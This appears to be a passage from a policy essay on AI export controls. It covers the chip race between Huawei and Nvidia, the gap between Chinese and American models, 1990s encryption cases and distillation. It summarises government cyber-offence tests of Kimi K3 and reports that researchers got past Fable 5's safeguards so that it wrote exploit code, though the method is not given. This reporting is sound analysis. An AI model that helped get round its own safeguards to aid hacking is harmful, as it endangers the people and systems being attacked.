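Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, also make AI chips. Companies other than Nvidia and Huawei sold about 38 per cent of the chips in IDC's count. On the generous assumption that all of these chips were Chinese and as fast as Huawei's, China's total output would be about 9 per cent of Nvidia's. But China needs only enough chips for itself, while Nvidia supplies the whole world. On Epoch AI's earlier estimates, China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Huawei's output in 2026 alone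 would add almost three-quarters to that stock.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay far below Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. This forecast is on the low side because it excludes chips with ordinary memory. In a much more optimistic case, where China expands its HBM production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million that year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

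In the long term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor on top of another, which fits more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to extend the method to its Ascend AI chips in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. The Dutch company Besi, which makes such machines, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

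### Beijing's pressure on buyers

Beijing is partly responsible for Nvidia's decline in China. Jensen Huang says his company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. But by the time he persuaded Washington to allow H200 sales, Beijing had begun steering companies towards Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

Many Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if they were free to. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers preferred Western chips when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips was buggy, unstable and poorly documented. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

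Huawei benefits from a protected market. Its chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, though Huawei may have overtaken it since. At its September conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

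### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 until the latest comparison, every leading model on the index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese companies lead, were four months behind the best closed models.

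Both figures predate Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had cut the gap from months to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Developments in the months since suggest that his claim was premature.

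Artificial Analysis, a testing company, averages ten tests of skills such as coding, science and office work into an index. In early October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), by a Chinese commentator. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on its release later that month. It was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 4 December, American companies had released stronger models and K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

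The gap therefore depends heavily on the day of measurement, and an average over many months is a better guide than any single release. It may also be better to measure the gap in time than in points. EconoTimes reports that on another index K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match the level of a closed American model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* records that the model generated 150 million tokens to reach its score, against a median of 87 million. Users of such a model need more computing power for each answer.

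DeepSeek is further back. Its latest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, scores below K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, though DeepSeek built it mainly for speed and low cost (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, an individual's notes on a chart of test ratings, puts the larger V4 Pro about 450 points and six to nine months behind the American leaders in mid-2026. A 400-point lead on such a scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if an American model solves 80 per cent of tasks, a Chinese model 450 points behind solves about 23 per cent.

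### Kimi K3's hacking tests

The gap was wider in hacking, the skill that most worries the British and American governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together a week after its release, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a model must take over in 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

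| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | 24 per cent | Far higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Whole network taken over | 1 of 10 attempts | Not reported | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

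The difference in full control is too large to be chance. The complete takeovers are weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45 per cent. The network also had no defenders or alarms, so a model that took it over completely might still fail against a well-run company.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap between the public versions would therefore have been smaller than the gap in these scores. The two institutes called the results preliminary, partly because they could run only some of their usual tests on K3.

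*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026. Later tests will be harder to interpret because, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, so a low score will no longer show what Moonshot can build.

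### Doing more with fewer chips

A rough calculation shows how a country can be far behind in chips but only months behind in models. Suppose the largest training runs use four times as much computing each year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level. The effective computing behind the best model then grows twelvefold a year. If the leader always has 3.5 times as much effective computing as another company, that company is six months behind. If the leader has 25 times as much, the company is almost 16 months behind.

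On these assumptions, the measured lag of four to seven months means that Chinese companies are short of computing power by a factor of two to four in their best training runs. The factor of 25 is larger because it compares one year's production by Huawei and Nvidia. Nvidia's customers are spread around the world and use many of their chips to serve users. Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, and on smuggled and rented ones, which may provide almost half of their computing power. Some may also have saved computing power by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

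Efficient training helps as well. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its parts, so it needs far less calculation than its size suggests. According to 佘, Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own changes to this design, to the way the model attends to long texts and to the training procedure. Moonshot had reason to stress originality because American rivals were accusing Chinese developers of copying. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's savings in memory use and its training on machine-written text as proof that hardware controls alone will not hold China back, though it accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power. But American companies can use the same methods, many of which Chinese companies publish. More efficient methods reduce the computing power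 needed to reach a given level of performance, so they narrow the gap only while Chinese companies have methods that American companies lack.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, with a combined peak speed equal to about 300 H100s. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s is equal to about 245. Huawei's system needs five times as many chips and roughly four times as much electricity, but China has plenty of electricity.

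Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips, but not all at full speed. Huawei groups the chips into racks of 64, with 16 racks in each of eight pods, and data travelling between pods shares connections that may be congested. This arrangement suits running a mixture-of-experts model, because each chip can hold a few experts and exchange very short messages, 96 per cent of which are two bytes long, according to Huawei. Training sends much more data between chips, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system would handle that traffic.

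Chinese developers have been open about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having used less computing power in training. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips and its return to Nvidia are hard to explain without a shortage, although developers could also use one to excuse a weaker product.

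### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking or slow it down?

Critics such as Huang say the controls created Huawei's AI chip business by giving it Nvidia's customers. Supporters answer that China was going to build the industry anyway, and that the controls have held it back. Epoch AI leans towards the supporters, concluding that the controls have slowed Huawei and raised its costs but have not stopped it.

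China's AI chip industry began before the US controls, as supporters of the controls argue. China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, a year before Washington put the company on the Entity List and four years before the limits on AI chips. BeiDou, too, was older than the shock that people credit with starting it. But the dates do not show how fast the chip industry would have grown without the controls. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software when they could buy from Nvidia.

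Much of the argument comes from treating two kinds of control as one. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while a ban on selling them lithography machines and memory limits how many chips they can make. The ban on finished chips can speed up production only while the chipmakers are short of customers. In September 2026 Huawei was short of supply, so further limits on Nvidia's sales would have added little to Huawei's output, though they would still have pushed Chinese programmers to improve its software.

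The clearest evidence that the supply controls are having an effect is the change from Huawei's 910C to its 950, two chips designed a year apart. The 910C, built with TSMC's processors and Korean memory, had 80 per cent of an H100's speed, while the 950, built with mainly Chinese suppliers, had 50 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, noticed this step backwards in Huawei's own published plans. Another explanation is that Huawei chose smaller chips so that it could make more of them, but it would have had less need to do so if it could still order from TSMC.

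Events after Washington loosened the limits support the critics. Many Chinese companies that had turned to Huawei wanted to go back to Nvidia when the H20 and then the H200 became legal, but Beijing discouraged them. The controls had probably helped persuade Chinese leaders that American supplies were unreliable, and loosening them did not change the leaders' minds. Sales of the H200 might have done less to weaken Huawei than their supporters hoped, because Beijing was deciding how many of the chips to let in.

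The size of the delay is still a guess, but the next two years should show which restrictions matter most. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM on Huawei's side. It still expects the computing power Huawei gets from that memory to be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, because Nvidia's chips will do far more calculation per gigabyte. If both forecasts hold, that would suggest that the restrictions on lithography, which help to keep Huawei's processors weak, have come to matter more than those on memory.

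## Controlling information: encryption code and AI models

A finished AI model is a file that can be sent over a network, whereas lithography machines and memory chips have to be physically shipped. At one byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

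Export licences are much less useful for controlling information than hardware because information is easy to copy. Someone who smuggles ten gyroscopes must take the same risk again to get ten more, whereas someone who gets one copy of a program can make any number, as can everyone they share it with. Officials who control hardware can tolerate some leakage if the total stays small, but one leak can defeat a control on information if it reaches people who are willing to share it.

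A second difficulty is that published information is exempt, so an owner can remove a program or design from the controls by printing it or posting it online. The exemption makes sense because licensing cannot keep foreign buyers from getting information that is already public. In the 1990s, the US government refused to apply the exemption to encryption software in electronic form, and the disputes that followed are the closest precedent for controls on AI models.

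### A program printed as a book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. From 1992 it used 128-bit keys, far longer than the 40 bits that companies could easily export. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Encryption was then on the Munitions List, so customs officers investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting arms without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then the copies abroad could not be recalled.

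PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. MIT Press published the source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes, more than 6,000 pages, and sent them to Europe. Each line carried a checksum, a short code calculated from its characters, so that scanning software could flag misread lines. More than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours, about ten minutes a page, turning the pages back into a working program, which they then gave away to the rest of the world.

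The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 allowed printed encryption code to be exported freely but required a licence for the same code on a disk or a website. The government reserved the right to control print that a scanner could easily read, but never used it. The distinction had some logic, because retyping or scanning a program takes effort and introduces mistakes. But that effort would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service, which could hire people to retype the code.

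Nobody could export a large AI model this way. At 2,000 weights to a page, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 billion pages.

### Code in court

Three Americans asked the courts to strike down the licence requirement for encryption code. They mainly argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code, which programmers write and read, as a form of speech.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed the book but classified a floppy disk with the same code as a munition, partly because each program was in its own file, ready for a computer to use. Karn sued, and in March 1996 Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against him. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department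 puts on the Munitions List. He assumed that the code was speech, but held that the government could restrict it because the restriction was aimed at foreign use of encryption and not at the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because the Commerce Department had just taken over commercial encryption controls, and its rules might allow a court to review the decision.

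Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech. She then ruled that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule requiring government permission before speaking, which American courts seldom allow. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not subject their decisions to court review. But the panel ruled only on source code and left open how the law treats object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. In September the full appeals court decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion.

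Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook, but needed a licence to post most of the programs. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people mostly use source code to make a computer do something, not to express ideas. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It said the government would have to show that the harms it feared were real. It left the lower court to decide whether the licence requirement met that test.

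No court ever settled the question. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let anyone post encryption source code online if they sent the government the web address, so all three men could do what they had asked to do. Bernstein tried again in 2002, but a judge dismissed his case the following year and told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe the history of these controls as an interplay between security and commerce, and the end of the lawsuits fits that description because the government gave way mainly to business. In doing so, it avoided a ruling that might have limited its power over other kinds of code.

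The only appeals ruling against licensing is therefore not a precedent, and the surviving ruling holds only that source code deserves some protection. That may do little to help a company that wants to publish model weights. The judges who sided with Bernstein and Junger relied on the fact that programmers read source code and learn from it. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, so weights are closer to object code. However, researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and they publish what they learn.

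### The control on model weights

BIS first put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, in the same framework that set country caps on chips. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Officials cannot easily define how capable a model is, but a developer can count the operations used to train it.

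A cluster of 25,000 H100s would take about 47 days to do 10²⁶ operations at its full 16-bit speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so a run of this size would take nearly four months. Even if every chip had run at full speed, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have used only about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ limit.

A fixed limit of this kind gets looser as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer in January 2027 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and would need no licence. A fixed limit on chip speed, by contrast, gets stricter as chips improve.

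The control did not apply to open-weight models. BIS could hardly have included them without rewriting the exemption for published information, and it judged that they were bringing more benefit than risk. BIS also meant to leave out closed models weaker than the best open one, because requiring a licence for those would achieve nothing. In effect, the best open model set the floor for the control. In 1995 the Stanford team had wanted to set the floor for computers in the same way, at the fastest one that could not be controlled. But a single company can raise the floor for models overnight by publishing a better one.

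Faegre Drinker points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to cover weights made abroad on American chips by adding a foreign-direct product rule for weights. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud companies that help train a controlled model for a customer with a foreign parent. If the US subsidiary of a foreign company rents an American data centre to train a model, the cloud company exports nothing during training, but the customer might send the finished weights to its parent the day it receives them.

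A licence requirement does not stop thieves, who would not apply for a licence. The control would mostly have affected developers who wanted to keep copies of their own models in foreign data centres, where they can serve local customers faster. It could have led them to guard those copies better.

No one knows how well these controls would have worked, because BIS never enforced them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, but the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists the entry among the provisions that BIS then removed, and BIS did not replace it with another control on weights. A company that sends closed weights abroad must still check who will receive them and for what purpose, as it would for any unlisted item.

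### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government has cut off foreign access to a running model once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. The letter required a licence to export either model to any destination or to release it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent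 resident, so the requirement covered foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Export-grade ciphers had weakened American websites for a similar reason, because the same service had to handle both American and foreign users.

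Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

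Anthropic argued that this gave a foreign user nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. If those results are right, a control aimed at this particular finding would fail the old test of foreign availability.

The government's case is stronger if it was worried about the next way around Fable 5's safeguards. Without them, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that perfect safeguards are probably not possible at present and that someone will probably find a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.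 Nothing comparable was available from China, since Kimi K3, the best open-weight model a month later, could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into full control of the target.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That is awkward for the government, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kessler also said BIS had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, as it would on a licence application, and did not have to.

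The two sides were also already on bad terms. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A private letter to one company gave outsiders little evidence for judging whether the concern about hacking was a pretext, and the earlier dispute does not show that it was. Reuters reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what legal authority, technical evaluation and review process the letter was based on, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

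On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The government therefore restored some access to the stronger model first, which makes sense if it cared mainly about knowing who the users were.

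Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and both models returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security weaknesses in its models, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

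The letter worked well as a bargaining tool. Nobody has published evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using the models, so it is impossible to say whether the letter kept anything from one. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary pre-release testing scheme that President Trump had set up on 2 June.

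### Was access an export?

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

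The main objection is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives only answers. BIS had held since 2009 that remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry relied on three BIS opinions to that effect, which were still on the bureau's website. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the condition was that foreign users could not download the software or receive its code. Fable 5's users met that condition. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS plainly had that power already.

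The deemed export rule is also hard to apply to foreign nationals who use a model inside the United States, because it covers only releases of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because the person has not learned anything about the underlying technology. A user who types a question to Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights or design.

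The provision on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the whole world, including Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown add that the rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and that Lutnick did not identify any such item.

Harvard Law Review considers a possible government argument that a model's answers leak the model, because a rival can train on them. In response, the essay compares the answers to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country does count as an export, though Fable 5's users do not receive object code.

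The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another possible answer, that a single reply could itself be controlled technology, for example if it explained how to make a controlled item. This seems a sounder basis for a control, because a reply does reach the user. But it would cover only certain replies, while Lutnick's requirement covered the models as a whole.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software, since anyone could sign up to use Fable 5. That argument is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because if users never received the model, Anthropic had not published it.

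On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The encryption cases produced some rulings before the government changed its rules, but no court ruled on this order. That leaves some of these questions unsettled, and the Commerce Department can try the same thing again.

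BIS was more cautious in its November rule on remote access, which controls the chips rather than access to them. Chips cross borders, so BIS clearly has the authority to control them.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but could serve foreign users through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

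The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which would include the weights of Kimi K3, since China cannot take them back. Other open-source exports would still need a licence, though a simpler one, so Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a future model. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in October that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

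Woodward and Rogoyski had argued in August that smaller countries could use open-weight models as insurance against losing access to American ones, but that this insurance was more exposed to politics than people assumed. The draft partly supports their argument. A country that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep it but cannot count on getting the next one.

### Copying a model through its answers

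Even if a developer keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. They send the model many questions, record the answers and train another model to give similar ones. This doesn't require the original weights, and the second model may have a quite different design. It learns to imitate the first model's behaviour on the kinds of question the copier asked.

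AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes a problem for export controls when a foreign rival uses it to copy a model. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Copying a model by training on its answers involves little data. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Copiers can spread their questions over many accounts, and many of those questions look like ordinary use. An inspector monitoring network traffic would see nothing unusual.

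Distillation also has limits. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the copy is likely to be weaker in areas the questions didn't cover. Because the copier learns from a leader's answers, distillation helps a follower catch up much more than it helps anyone get ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. Developers who copy have reason to deny it, and American companies have reason to exaggerate it, since the accusation suggests that their rivals could not have done as well alone.

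Companies can make their models harder to copy. Hawley, in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*, reports that an older, weaker model handles some Fable 5 requests that look like distillation. A company can also limit how many questions each customer asks, or show only the model's final answer and not its reasoning, so that a copier has less to learn from. All of these measures make the product worse for honest customers, and a determined copier can partly get around them. The government has no obvious way to prevent copying better than the company can, because only the company sees the questions.

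### What can be recalled

| | Published program (PGP) | Guarded weights file | Hosted service (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds copies | Anyone who wants one | The developer and its cloud partners | The developer and its cloud partners |
| What a user needs | A home computer | The file and a few dozen chips or more | An account |
| Main way it leaks | It is already public | Theft of a single copy | Training another model on the answers |
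| Who can recall it | Nobody | The developer, until a copy leaks | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |

The US government could recall Fable 5 within hours, without help from customs officers or foreign governments, because every user depended on computers that one American company controlled. Among earlier dual-use controls, only control over the GPS signal gave it that power over a product already in use. The recall stopped only future use, so anyone who had collected answers or found software flaws between 9 and 12 June still had them.

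A developer can delete its own copies of a weights file and tell its cloud partners to do the same. But if a copy is in a foreign data centre, the local government may be able to order the operator to keep it or hand it over. After a theft, neither the developer nor Washington can do much about the stolen copy.

Chip controls can still make a stolen model harder to use. Anyone could run PGP on a home computer, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to hold its weights. That takes 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which cost about $950,000 at $27,000 a chip. Any government and many companies could afford that, so chip controls would not stop a thief from running the model. But they would limit how many copies the thief could run at once, which matters for tasks such as searching millions of programs for flaws.

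An open-weight model is hard to control because it is as public as PGP and takes only as many chips to run as stolen weights would. If Moonshot removed Kimi K3 from its website, people who had already downloaded it could still use it. The developer's last chance to limit such a model is before release. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, but anyone who has the weights can try to train that ability back in.

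## What the controls cost civilian research and industry

The June 2026 U.S. order against Anthropic's models targeted foreign intelligence services, but it also cut off ordinary American customers. Older controls similarly burdened airlines, universities and camera makers. The best-known case involved a gyroscope about an inch across.

### The chip in the airliner

The QRS-11 is a two-ounce gyroscope on a chip that used to sell for less than $2,000. Boeing's jets carried it in a backup instrument that shows pilots an artificial horizon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses*. The Maverick air-to-ground missile used the same chip for guidance. In July 1993 the State Department decided the chip had significant military utility, which put it on the Munitions List.

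The chip was on the arms list because a missile used it, even though it was imprecise. Its bias drifted by roughly 0.01 degree per second, or 36 degrees per hour, more than 70 times the 0.5 degree per hour at which the Commerce list starts to cover ordinary gyroscopes.

The Commerce Department usually applies a 25 per cent minimum to American parts in foreign products, but the Munitions List has no such minimum. Under the State Department's reading, a $2,000 chip made the backup instrument a military item, and the instrument in turn made a $60 million jet a military item, although the chip was only about 0.003 per cent of the jet's value. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) notes that more than 80 per cent of the chips were reportedly in commercial use.

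Between 2000 and 2003 Boeing exported 94 jets containing the chip without an arms licence. Nineteen went to China, to which American law forbids all arms sales. The State Department told Boeing to stop, but Boeing's lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction over airliners, and the company kept delivering them. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine*, Boeing executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart.

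That argument is good for jets but weaker for spare parts. FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*, which describes an earlier draft of the charges, counts 96 aircraft and 27 spare units. A spare unit costs far less than a jet and is easier to open.

In late 2003, the dispute held up two 737s bound for China until President Bush signed a last-minute waiver at the request of Boeing's chief executive. The State Department changed its rule in January 2004, and BIS's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) put the new arrangement into effect a month later. Two versions of the chip moved to the Commerce Department's control if they were built into a civil aircraft's backup instrument, or if the exporter was shipping them solely for that purpose. Loose chips shipped to foreign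 instrument makers still needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the know-how for making them stayed under the State Department's control. The compromise allowed the airliners to be exported while keeping controls on the chips that a missile builder could most easily use.

Boeing settled the case in 2006 for $15 million, out of a possible $43 million, and accepted an outside compliance officer for two years. Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties* reports that two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3, paid another $7 million over the same chip. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006) argued that Boeing got off lightly, since it defied an order, paid a trivial sum and saw the rule rewritten to suit it. The penalty was under 0.3 per cent of the value of the 94 jets, which were worth about $5.6 billion at $60 million each.

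Boeing's defiance also hid what the rule would have cost. If the company had obeyed and found neither a waiver nor a different gyroscope, it would have lost the 19 Chinese sales, worth about $1.1 billion, probably to Airbus. BIS ended the last special controls on the chip in 2016, and nobody commented on that part of the proposal. The American company Emcore now makes the chip and, referring to the rules that go with the Munitions List (ITAR), sells it as the *QRS-11 Single-Axis Analog Gyroscope (Non-ITAR)*.

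### University research

In 1999 the United States moved all satellites and their parts to the Munitions List, because Congress feared that American companies had passed rocket and satellite know-how to China. Universities were not the target, but they build scientific instruments for satellites and need details such as the spacecraft's size, connectors and power supply. *Summary of ITAR Dilemma Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, describes manufacturers warning that even these details might be controlled. A university might then have to keep them from its foreign students.

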